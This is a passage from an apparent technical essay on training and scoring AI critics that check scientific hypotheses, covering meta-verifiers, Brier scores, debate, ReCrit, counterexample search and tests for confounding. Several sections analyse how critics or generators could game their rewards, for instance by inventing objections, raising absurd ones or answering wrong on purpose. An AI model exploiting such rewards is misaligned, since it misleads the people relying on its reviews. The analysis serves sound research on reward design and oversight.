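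As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues then had the critic analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with those of experts, but give no figure.

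The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grading. They show that the whole procedure works on competition mathematics, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

A critic can fool a meta-verifier more easily than a fixed rule. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to say whether an image matched its description. In one version, the critic explained each mismatch in words, and another model compared the explanation with a reference. In the other, the critic drew a box around the faulty area, and a formula measured how much the box overlapped the correct one. The two versions were almost equally accurate on a separate set of images, at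 66.2% and 66.1% for one model and 67.0% and 67.1% for another. Checking a box took about a thousandth of the time needed to check an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training a critic to give verdicts and locate flaws as separate tasks raised accuracy slightly, by 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points. Multiplying the two rewards, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, gives a critic with the wrong verdict no reward for its explanation, so it learns little about finding flaws while its verdicts are still poor.

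A scientific critic can name the line of code, the row of data or the sentence where an analysis goes wrong. If someone has planted the error, a program can check whether the critic found the right place. The critic might still choose that place for the wrong reason, so location is better as a first check than as the whole reward.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A critic can also state how likely it is that an objection is correct. The builder can then use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a critic that reports its actual estimate. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the objection is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. If a critic estimates a 70% chance that an objection is correct, its expected score by that estimate is 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.30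 if it reports 100% and 0.25 if it reports 50%. Exaggeration and excessive caution therefore both worsen its expected score.

This rule rewards honest probabilities but not finding flaws. A critic that chooses its own objections could raise an absurd one, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score. The builder should therefore choose the question, for instance whether a planned experiment will give the predicted result. If a judge decides the outcome, the critic learns to predict the judge's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

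A narrow question also tends to get a better answer. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, asked Gemini models how confident they were in code they had written. Their Brier scores were much better for the one requirement under dispute than for the whole program, which can fail because of a single overlooked case. Similarly, a critic will probably be better at predicting whether the vitamin D link survives a comparison of equally healthy people than whether the whole hypothesis is true.

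### Zero-sum debate

In a debate, the critic earns its reward by defeating an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy. They also proved that, if both models play perfectly, a judge able to check only simple steps could reach correct answers to far harder problems.

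A critic that must attack whatever the generator proposes has different incentives from a critic rewarded for confirmed flaws. Suppose the first critic gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it concedes that a hypothesis is sound, it gets −1. If it invents a flaw that has probability f of convincing the judge, it gets 2f − 1 on average, which is better however small f is. It should therefore attack every true hypothesis with the most convincing objection it can invent. Only the generator's rebuttal, and the judge's ability to follow it, protect the hypothesis.

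Debate can work well when the judge can check what the debaters say. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. But the debaters could quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, came closer to empirical science. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one. The truth of these claims was already known, so one side had good evidence.

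Other work from 2025 gives reasons for caution. *Debate or Vote* examined a looser kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and revise their answers without a judge or a winner. Across seven benchmarks, majority voting among the models produced most of the gain, and discussion added little. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed a weakness in the original proposal. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that its opponent can't find the error, even when it knows there is one. In their version, one debater breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one, if small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. Many scientific arguments may not meet this condition, because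 they rest on a long series of somewhat doubtful auxiliary assumptions.

Rewarding one reviewer for defeating another would discourage the false consensus that Qiu and Gill found among code reviewers, but it would also encourage reviewers to invent objections.

### Rewarding the generator's reply

A critic's usefulness depends on whether the generator accepts good objections and rejects bad ones. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to respond better to criticism, but doesn't train a critic. A model answers a multiple-choice question in chemistry, biology or earth science, then receives a message that disputes the answer, asks the model to check it or agrees with it. The message gives no new information. The model then answers again.

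If only the second answer counts, a model that corrects a mistake earns the same as one that was right all along. A model that abandons a correct answer earns the same as one that never knew it. ReCrit rewards the change instead:

- +1 for going from wrong to right
- −1 for going from right to wrong
- +0.6 for staying right
- −0.1 for staying wrong

These numbers give an advantage to keeping the first answer. On a question with two possible answers, switching raises the expected reward only when the model assigns its first answer less than a 41% chance of being right. If only the final answer counted, the threshold would be 50%.

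After training, the larger of two Qwen models answered 55.6% of questions correctly following the message, up from 45.4%. In an ablation, which removes or adds one part of a system to measure its contribution, rewarding the final answer alone gave 45.0%, slightly worse than no training. Rewarding the change gave 50.1%, and adjusting the weights and concentrating training on the second answer brought it to 53.0%. A separate model that reviewed the answers at the end added the remaining 2.6 points. It corrected more wrong answers, but the share of questions that went from right to wrong also rose, from 1.7% to 4.6%.

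The reward is higher for going from wrong to right than for being right twice, so a model could gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues mainly train the second answer, which limits this incentive, and the larger model's first answers didn't get worse. A bigger limitation for a scientific loop is that the messages contained no arguments, so the models learned when to reconsider an answer but had no chance to learn how to weigh a critic's evidence.

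Bui tried to stop the model from backing down needlessly, without training it. Before reading a complaint, the model privately records its main claims, what it has checked and how confident it is in each claim. Bui calls these entries bets, although the model has nothing at stake. The model is told to keep a claim and ask what failed if the complaint is vague and its confidence in the claim is at least 50%. If the complaint is specific, it is told to investigate.

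In one test, five Gemini models each had to defend 15 sound reports against mistaken complaints. They spoiled 41 of the 75 reports without the record, 9 when they wrote it before reading the complaint, and 34 when they wrote it afterward. They fixed real errors almost as often with the record as without it, in 23 of 25 flawed reports compared with 24. Prompts that only told models to stand firm made them reject more valid hints as well.

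The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of the 15 reports without the record and one with it, so the record could not have helped there. In a code review, though, it wrongly withdrew approval of about 9% of satisfied requirements without the record and none with it. The complaints came from simulated users and usually offered no evidence, which makes them easier to resist than a detailed but mistaken critique. A recorded guess can also do harm. On financial questions, the smaller models sometimes kept wrong calculations after a helpful hint.

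In the loop, the generator could write such a record before it receives the critic's objections, so the judge could see which claims a check had already backed. Adding a Brier score, which Bui didn't try, would penalize the generator when its stated confidence didn't match the outcome.

### When nobody can confirm the flaw

A builder who can't confirm that flaws are real may reward something easier to measure. In *HypoForge*, the discriminator is a language model that rates each hypothesis from 0 to 1 on grounding in evidence, causal plausibility, clarity and novelty. It also gives a pass or fail on falsifiability, consistency with theory and whether data could check the hypothesis. The total score is the geometric mean of the four ratings, or zero if the hypothesis fails any of the other three tests. A true hypothesis that contradicts accepted theory can therefore score zero.

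Average hypothesis quality was 0.785 with guidance that HypoForge had distilled from the discriminator's feedback, and 0.724 without guidance. The same discriminator also scored the hypotheses, so their coverage of a reference list, 65% compared with 41%, is more independent evidence of improvement. However, the discriminator gives a critic no reason to look for a fact that would prove a plausible hypothesis wrong.

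*HypoForge* does use data in its separate testing stage, where the score is the share of known true hypotheses that the system's experiments confirm with a p-value below 0.05. This measures only power, so an experiment designer that confirmed every hypothesis would get a perfect score. Adding false hypotheses and penalizing the designer for each one it confirmed would also measure the Type I error rate.

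Mathematics suits the more demanding rewards because a written proof contains everything needed to find its errors. A judge can also confirm some flaws in empirical work, such as a program that drops the wrong rows or a cited paper that doesn't support the claim, by running the code or reading the paper. Rewarding confirmed flaws should therefore work for these cases too, as should a meta-verifier trained on experts' ratings. A builder can also plant such errors, which avoids relying on a judge's opinion.

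Checking other flaws requires facts that aren't in the write-up. If a survey didn't measure people's health, rereading the write-up can't show whether poor health explains the link between vitamin D and depression. A meta-verifier could only rate how plausible the objection sounded, so training on its ratings would reward plausible objections, much as HypoForge rewards plausible hypotheses. In a debate, the more persuasive side would win, even if it was wrong.

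The confirmed-flaw rule needs a third outcome for such cases. Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of being confirmed, a 5% chance of being refuted and an 85% chance of remaining unsettled. If unsettled objections count as false flags and c = 1, raising it loses 0.80 points on average, and the critic learns never to mention unmeasured confounders. If they count as zero, raising it gains 0.05 points on average. But the critic could then add any number of objections that nobody can settle without losing points, so each objection should carry a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.02, this objection would still be worth raising, but one with a 1% chance of being confirmed and no chance of being refuted would not.

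Proper scoring rules work well for experiments that someone will run. The critic states the probability of a particular result, and the experiment shows whether that result occurs, so no judge has to assess an argument. Past experiments give faster feedback, but the model may remember their results. ReCrit's reward can likewise use settled questions, though the model may remember those answers too.

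New experiments are expensive, so a laboratory will test only the hypotheses that the critic approved. It would then discover when the critic had approved a false hypothesis, but never when the critic had rejected a true one. Training on those results would make the critic steadily more likely to reject hypotheses, since it would never be penalized for doing so. To prevent this, the laboratory also has to test a random sample of the rejected hypotheses.

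## Searching for counterexamples

Counterexamples are a good place for a critic to start, because a judge can check them without weighing a long argument. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) writes a general claim as H(x) ⇒ P(x), meaning that every case x that meets the conditions H also has the property P. A counterexample is a case where H is true and P is false, such as a black swan for the claim that all swans are white. A judge can easily focus on whether the case lacks P and neglect whether it meets H.

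### The procedure

1. Restate the claim so that its scope and quantifier are explicit. The scope is the set of cases the claim covers. The quantifier is the part that makes it a claim about all of them, most of them, their average or at least one. "Vitamin D reduces depression" specifies neither, but "among adults with a severe deficiency, a daily supplement lowers the average depression score within six months" specifies both.
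2. Write down which result would count against the claim.
3. List the places where the claim is most likely to fail. These include boundary cases (zero, one, a person just below the threshold for deficiency), extreme values (the highest dose, the oldest patients) and neighbouring populations (people with a mild deficiency). A failure outside the scope doesn't refute the claim, but it shows where the scope has to end.
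4. Generate candidates, by reasoning about why the claim might fail and, where possible, by computer search.
5. Check each candidate by a means independent of the critic, such as a calculation, a program or a new measurement. For mathematics, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recommends the same separation, with a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof), computer algebra or a human expert as the checker.
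6. If a candidate passes the check, reject the claim or narrow it, and treat the narrowed claim as new.

For example, suppose a generator proposes that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The first three values, 41, 43 and 47, are prime, but a single value that isn't would refute the hypothesis. A critic that tries the numbers in order from 0 finds 40 primes before the first failure, but one that looks at the formula can go straight to n = 41, because 41 then divides all three terms. The result is 1,763, or 41 × 43, which anyone can check by multiplying.

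The generator might now narrow the claim to "every n except 41". But n = 40 gives 41 × 41, and if the generator excludes 40 as well, n = 44 gives 43 × 47. Finally, it can restrict the claim to "every n below 40", which is true but covers only 40 cases, all of which the critic has already checked, so it predicts nothing new. To prevent this, the judge can ask the generator to justify each exclusion and, following Popper's rule for rescues, to name untested cases in which the narrowed claim could still fail.

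### Exceptions to averages

A claim about an average can be true despite many exceptions. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points on average, and the change is normally distributed across patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. Blood pressure then rises in about 21% of patients. A critic could find thousands of these patients without casting doubt on the claim. To refute it, the critic would need the average change in a representative sample of the patients the claim covers.

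A claim about averages can still be universal. For example, a single age group in which average blood pressure doesn't fall is a counterexample to the claim "The drug lowers average blood pressure in every age group." However, a critic that searches enough small groups will find one that looks like an exception by chance, so it needs to confirm the exception in new data. Failed examples don't refute a claim that something exists, because even if a thousand compounds fail to block an enzyme, another might still block it.

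### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, and told them each time whether their numbers fitted. The rule was "any rising numbers", but 2-4-6 suggests a narrower one, such as "even numbers rising by two". Someone who believes this and tries only sets that fit that guess, such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, will hear "yes" every time and never learn that the rule is broader.

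| Numbers proposed | Fit "even numbers rising by two" | Fit "any rising numbers" | Wason's answer | Belief refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | No | No |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only 1-2-3 separates the two rules. 6-4-2 also breaks the believed rule, but it gets the answer that both rules predict. Proposing numbers that break the believed rule is therefore not enough, and the critic needs a rival rule in mind and a case on which the two disagree.

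Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who were right the first time had made 1.79 proposals that contradicted their current belief for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

A critic should test both cases that fit a hypothesis and cases that don't, because it doesn't know in advance how the hypothesis might be wrong. Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that the right test depends on the kind of error. If a hypothesis is too broad, only cases that fit it can refute it. For example, if someone thinks the rule is "any rising numbers" and it is actually "even numbers rising by two", then 1-2-3 refutes the hypothesis because it fits the hypothesis but breaks the rule. If a hypothesis is too narrow, only cases that don't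 fit it can reveal the error. When the hypothesis and the rule overlap partly or not at all, either kind of test can work.

The claim that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" implies that no other numbers fit, so 1-2-3, which also fits, refutes it. 1-2-3 doesn't refute the weaker claim that all even numbers rising by two fit, which is true. Scientific claims often don't make this distinction clear. "This gene causes the disease" may or may not mean that nothing else does, and the critic should specify which is meant when it restates the claim.

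### How language models search

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar number games to eleven language model set-ups, none newer than 2025. Each played 80 games with up to 45 tests, and the first three numbers always fitted at least four different rules. With instructions like Wason's, the models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. All eleven proposed more numbers that fitted their current guess than contradicted it.

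Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first, "Think in opposites", is an instruction to reverse one property of the last test. The second is an instruction to give two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't, so that a "no" becomes evidence for the second rule. For the six set-ups that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. For the other five, which started at 19%, it rose to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

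Testing habits don't explain all the differences between models, because better reasoning can evidently make up for some poor tests. When Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% of games, even though it tried far fewer numbers that contradicted its guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. The first three items might all be vertebrates when the rule is "animals", so a model that guesses "vertebrates" has to try something like an insect to discover that its guess is too narrow. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of twelve models, solving 75% of 100 games, and 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. The best model without reasoning training solved 41%. Models that mostly tested cases fitting their guess did worse. But the games deliberately start from narrow examples, which favours tests outside the guess, so the result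 doesn't show that such tests are better in general.

GPT-5.2-Chat considered a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a", at some point in 92% of the games it lost. A model that looks for exceptions to the wrong kind of rule can run many tests without getting closer to the answer. A critic of a scientific hypothesis should therefore draw rival explanations from knowledge of the subject, then look for a case where their predictions differ from those of the hypothesis.

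### Counterexamples to faulty programs

REFUTE is a harder test than number games, which have simple rules. Sinha and colleagues built it from Codeforces, a website that runs programming competitions. Each task gives the model a problem and a program that solves it incorrectly. The claim is that the program gives the right answer for every permitted input, and the model has to find a permitted input for which it doesn't. One script checks that the input is permitted (H), and another checks whether the program's answer is right (P) by comparing it with the output of a correct program. Neither check relies on the model's opinion.

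Sinha and colleagues started with 647 problems from January 2024 to January 2025 and removed those that were too easy, had several correct outputs or used an interactive grader. For the rest, they preferred faulty programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another competitor broke them. They also dropped 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute and 21 in which the programmer had planted a trap, leaving 324.

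With a plain prompt, the best model, o3-mini, found counterexamples to 8.6% of the programs, although it could be expected to solve 48.7% of the problems based on its competition rating. DeepSeek-R1 refuted 5.8% of the programs and could be expected to solve 44.0% of the problems. Part of this gap comes from how the faulty programs were selected, since half of them had passed at least 17 tests before failing. The solving rates are estimates because the models didn't attempt the problems.

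Seeing the correct program did little to help models find counterexamples. When Sinha and colleagues added it to the prompt, o3-mini's success rate rose only slightly, to 9.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 4.6%. Running the correct program helped more. In a further experiment, the models wrote a generator of random inputs for each faulty program. When the search could also run the correct program and compare the two, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 4.0% to 9.9%.

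Without the correct program, the models had to write their own simple but slow version for comparison. These versions were wrong so often that about 30% of all attempts ended in a false counterexample. A scientific critic runs the same risk if it reanalyses a dataset, gets a different result and assumes the generator made the mistake.

None of these models is newer than early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models, which are much better at programming and mathematics, would perform. But a builder can copy the design, because scoring doesn't require a judge to assess an argument.

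### Conjectures that AI systems refuted

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were finding counterexamples that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. The best known refutes the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes the conjecture, which is about functions made of polynomials that move the points of a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches or flattens the space around each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can return every point to where it started.

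On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had obtained with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) explains that the function meets the conjecture's condition because its determinant is −2 everywhere, but has no inverse because it sends three different points to the same place. A checker can confirm the determinant with computer algebra and the three points with simple arithmetic, without trusting the model or knowing how it found the formula. By contrast, several mathematicians had published proofs of the conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors.

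Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" from this one counterexample, because there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. But Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that others found an infinite family of counterexamples within a day and a geometric reason for them within four days. Gao also extends the construction to every higher dimension. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reaches essentially the same function from a simple starting polynomial. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open, so narrowing the claim to two dimensions leaves a substantial question, unlike narrowing the prime formula to n below 40.

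Other refutations are much harder to check. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that the number of such pairs in them grows faster than Erdős had predicted. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument, verified by the nine mathematicians who wrote it.

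That success inspired four mathematicians to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products of real numbers. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), a publicly available model also disproved it. But a key prompt included the unit-distance proof and an instruction to use that approach to disprove the conjecture. A critic evaluating a new hypothesis has no such hint and doesn't know whether a counterexample exists.

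Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, collected more than 15 counterexamples that GPT Pro models found over 12 months. He accepts one only if the conjecture was public before the search began, the counterexample respects all the conjecture's original conditions and quantifiers, and others can verify it independently. Some are very easy to verify. For example, under one conjecture, a coefficient of a certain polynomial is at most 5 × 1,281 = 6,405, but in the counterexample it is 7,125.

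A counterexample must satisfy the conjecture's original conditions, which rules out some impressive-looking results. Sra mentions a claimed AI disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, a statement about infinite groups. The disproof is reportedly invalid because the system used a group that the conjecture doesn't cover, so in REFUTE's terms the example may violate P but doesn't satisfy H.

### Refuting the wording

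Collections of successes don't show how often a search succeeds. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. They passed the unresolved ones to a stronger version and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new session of the same model accepted 84% of these, but no experts checked them, so the true number of refuted conjectures may be much lower.

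About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models were objects that a specialist would try first, according to the same kind of model review. Some were very simple, such as the group with one element or a graph with a single point. Often the authors had probably meant to exclude such cases but hadn't said so, or had said so elsewhere in the paper. The models had been prompted to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent such counterexamples.

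A counterexample may refute a hypothesis as worded but leave the underlying idea intact. The critic should still report it, because someone may later rely on the wording. But if it counts as a full refutation, the system will discard good hypotheses over missing qualifications. The critic should therefore state the smallest change that would exclude the counterexample. If the generator's notes or definitions already included the missing condition, the judge can correct the wording and let the critic continue. Otherwise, the change narrows the claim after the fact, and the judge should treat the result as a new hypothesis.

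A proof assistant can only check a proof against the statement it receives, so formal verification doesn't ensure that the statement is the intended one. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains one model to propose counterexamples and another to prove formally that they work. In one of its problems, a condition is removed from a mathematical statement and the task is to find a counterexample to what remains, which is also a good way to find out whether the condition is needed. An earlier draft of the paper displayed the wrong target for this problem, and the later version warns readers not to treat the outputs in that draft as verified for the correct target.

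### Explanations of neural networks

Researchers also use language models to explain what happens inside other language models, and these explanations are hypotheses that a critic can test with little effort. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which is active only on some texts. Another model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes what the feature detects, for example "step-by-step reasoning". More texts from the same set will tend to fit the explanation, much as 8-10-12 fits "even numbers rising by two".

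*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests such explanations with two kinds of possible counterexample. A language model proposes what the feature detects, then writes texts that contain no reasoning but might activate the feature, such as a cooking recipe full of words like "therefore" and "let me check". It also paraphrases reasoning texts that activated the feature, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The experimenters run every text through the model that contains the feature and measure the feature's activation. If the recipe activates it and the paraphrase doesn't, the feature probably responds to certain words rather than to reasoning.

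The measurement is independent of the critic, but it covers only half of the counterexample. Somebody still has to decide whether the recipe contains no reasoning and whether the paraphrase preserved the reasoning. The same language model also writes the final interpretation after seeing the counterexamples, so testing that interpretation would require new texts.

An explanation can also be too loose to identify a particular feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a description may predict when its feature is active yet fit unrelated features equally well. It recommends testing each description on texts that closely resemble those that activate the feature but shouldn't activate it themselves, and checking that the description distinguishes the feature from its neighbours.

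The survey also constructs a counterexample to a common inference about causes. In it, a model has three internal values. The first differs between two inputs, but the rest of the model does not use it. The second is inactive on both inputs, although altering it would change the output. The third produces the difference in output. Measuring activity would make the first value look important, and intervening would make the second look important, but neither explains what the model did with these inputs. To test an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, a critic also has to check that the value is active on the inputs in question and that the rest of the model uses it.

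## Searching for confounds and selection effects

A single counterexample rarely refutes a causal claim, because most causal claims are about averages. The critic has to find another explanation for the same data, and then a test that distinguishes the two, as 1-2-3 did in Wason's task. This matters most for observational data, where no experimenter decided who received what. People who take vitamins, for example, differ in many other ways from people who don't.

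### From the claim to the tests

1. State the causal claim as a change that somebody could make. "Vitamin D is linked to depression" leaves open what would happen if anyone intervened. "Raising adults' vitamin D from 30 to 75 nanomoles per litre of blood would lower their average depression score within six months" is a claim about an intervention.
2. Draw the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Include causes that the data don't measure.
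3. List the common causes by name, and write down how each affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.
4. Check the time order. The supposed cause has to come before the effect, and any variable the analysis adjusts for should describe the situation before the supposed cause.
5. Ask how each case got into the data, and who refused, dropped out or lacked a measurement. Then check the variables used for selection or adjustment for colliders, starting with those that have two or more arrows pointing at them.
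6. For each rival explanation, name a test that would come out differently if the rival were true.
7. Fix the analysis before running it, including the exclusions, the adjustments, the outcome and the smallest effect that the test must be able to detect.

Checking the time order also helps the critic spot mediators, the variables through which a cause works. If vitamin D improved sleep and better sleep relieved depression, sleep would be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study. Mediators and confounders can produce the same correlations, so telling them apart requires knowing what causes what, which the graph records.

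For vitamin D and depression, the critic's list of rivals might look like this.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Poor health lowers vitamin D and causes depression | Compare people in similar health | The link disappears |
| Depressed people stay indoors and get less sun | Follow people who aren't yet depressed | Low vitamin D doesn't predict new depression |
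| An unmeasured habit affects both | Try an outcome that the habit affects but vitamin D can't | The link appears there too |
| The way people entered the survey created the link | Repeat the analysis on a sample recruited differently | The link is absent |
| The generator picked the analysis that worked | Run the same analysis on new data | The link is absent |

The third test uses a placebo outcome, one that the supposed cause can't affect. Suppose a study finds that vaccinated old people die less often during the flu season. If they also die less often in the months before flu circulates, the vaccine can't explain that earlier difference, and they were probably healthier to begin with. A negative control applies the same logic but replaces the supposed cause instead of the outcome. To check whether a mother's smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight, an analyst can look at the father's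 smoking, which reflects much of the same family background but reaches the baby far less. If the father's smoking is linked equally strongly to birth weight, family background is the likelier explanation.

Both tests can mislead a critic. They detect only confounders that also affect the substitute, so finding no link with the substitute doesn't rule out other confounders. A study may also find no link because it is too small to detect one.

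### A selection effect in numbers

Selection effects deserve a separate search because they can be present in data that looks flawless. Suppose that in a group of 10,000 people, 10% have trait A and, independently, 10% have trait B. A registry then keeps only the people with at least one of these traits.

| | People with B | Share of them with A | People without B | Share of them with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
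| Everyone | 1,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 10% |
| People in the registry | 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 100% |

The registry holds 1,900 people: 100 with both traits, 900 with only A and 900 with only B. Everyone in it who lacks B has A, because the registry includes only people with at least one of the traits. A generator given only the registry data will find that people without B are ten times as likely to have A, and may propose that B protects against A. The pattern will hold in every new year of registry data, so repeating the analysis on that data won't reveal the error.

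Selection doesn't have to be this strict. If the registry also included 10% of the people with neither trait, it would gain 810 people. A would then occur in 53% of those without B, still more than five times the rate among those with B.

Adjusting for age, income or anything else in the registry won't correct the selection bias, because thousands of people are missing from the registry. To correct it, the critic needs either a sample of the whole population or a good estimate of how likely each kind of person was to be included. Asking how the cases got into the data takes almost no effort by comparison, and a critic can do it before looking at any numbers.

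### How strong a confounder would have to be

Critics often suspect a confounder that the data don't include. They can't adjust for it, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) traces this idea to a 1959 paper about smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain the whole difference, another factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

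In 2017, VanderWeele and Ding turned this reasoning into a single number, the confounding E-value. (The e-values that measure evidence in repeated statistical tests are unrelated.) It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Let *a* be the ratio that describes how strongly the confounder is associated with the exposure, and *b* the ratio for the outcome. The confounder can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

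ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the strength at which a confounder equally associated with both could account for the whole observed ratio. Setting a and b equal to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41. The critic should also calculate the E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. If that limit is 1.2, its E-value is 1.69, so a much weaker confounder could make the data compatible with no effect. If the interval includes 1, the data are already compatible with no effect, even without a confounder.

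The E-value formula applies to ratios above 1, so a protective ratio has to be inverted first. A ratio of 0.80 becomes 1.25, and its E-value is 1.81. Xiang and colleagues print a version of the formula without this step, which would give 1.20 for the same ratio, though the values in their tables are correct.

When the E-value is 3.41, one of the confounder's two associations can be weaker than that if the other is stronger, though the E-value is often misread as a minimum for both. With a risk ratio of 2, for example, a confounder with a = 2.5 and b = 6 would also be enough. But by the 1959 argument, if either association is 2 or less, the other can never make up for it, however strong it is.

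The E-value doesn't show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. That depends on the subject and on what the analysis has already adjusted for. Several weak confounders can together explain an association that none could explain alone. The E-value also doesn't account for reverse causation, measurement error or selection. In the registry example, the link doesn't exist in the population, but its ratio of 10 has an E-value of 19.5, which would make it seem almost impossible to explain away.

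A low E-value is a reason to look for confounders, but it doesn't show that there are any. If depression scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, agent A's estimate for a vitamin D difference of 50 nanomoles per litre corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.05 by VanderWeele and Ding's approximation for averages, and so to an E-value of about 1.3. Poor health could easily be that strongly associated with both vitamin D and depression.

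Current models can calculate E-values. Xiang and colleagues gave four models summaries of 11 results from four published studies and asked for the E-values without supplying the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the published values every time, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. A builder could avoid these errors by calculating the E-value with one line of code.

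The models differed more when asked whether an unmeasured confounder could explain each result. DeepSeek answered "possibly" for all 11 results, whose E-values ranged from 1.32 to 4.25. The other three models' answers roughly followed the size of the E-value. This shows that they interpreted the E-value sensibly, but not that their answers were right, because nobody knows which of the 11 results are confounded.

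### Naming the confounder

A critic's objection that "other factors may explain this" applies to every observational study, whether its conclusion is true or false, and a judge can't test it. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, found that models often go no further than this objection. They gave five models, mostly from 2024, short stories that each contained a causal trap, such as a confounder, a collider or reversed cause and effect. The models judged whether the causal claim was sound. GPT-4o then audited their reasoning without access to the correct answer, and the models answered again.

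In 51 of the stories, all five models failed even after the audit. Seventeen of these cases involved confounding. The models typically wrote that correlation is not causation, or that other factors might be involved, without naming the factor, which was seasonal variation in workloads in one case and market conditions in another. Some of the verdicts in this group were correct, but Chang and Geng still count them as failures, which is the right standard when someone has to test the critic's objections.

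In another 16 cases, the models accepted weak evidence for a causal claim, often "historical trends". In some of these, they cited the trends even though the story described a randomised trial, which is much better evidence.

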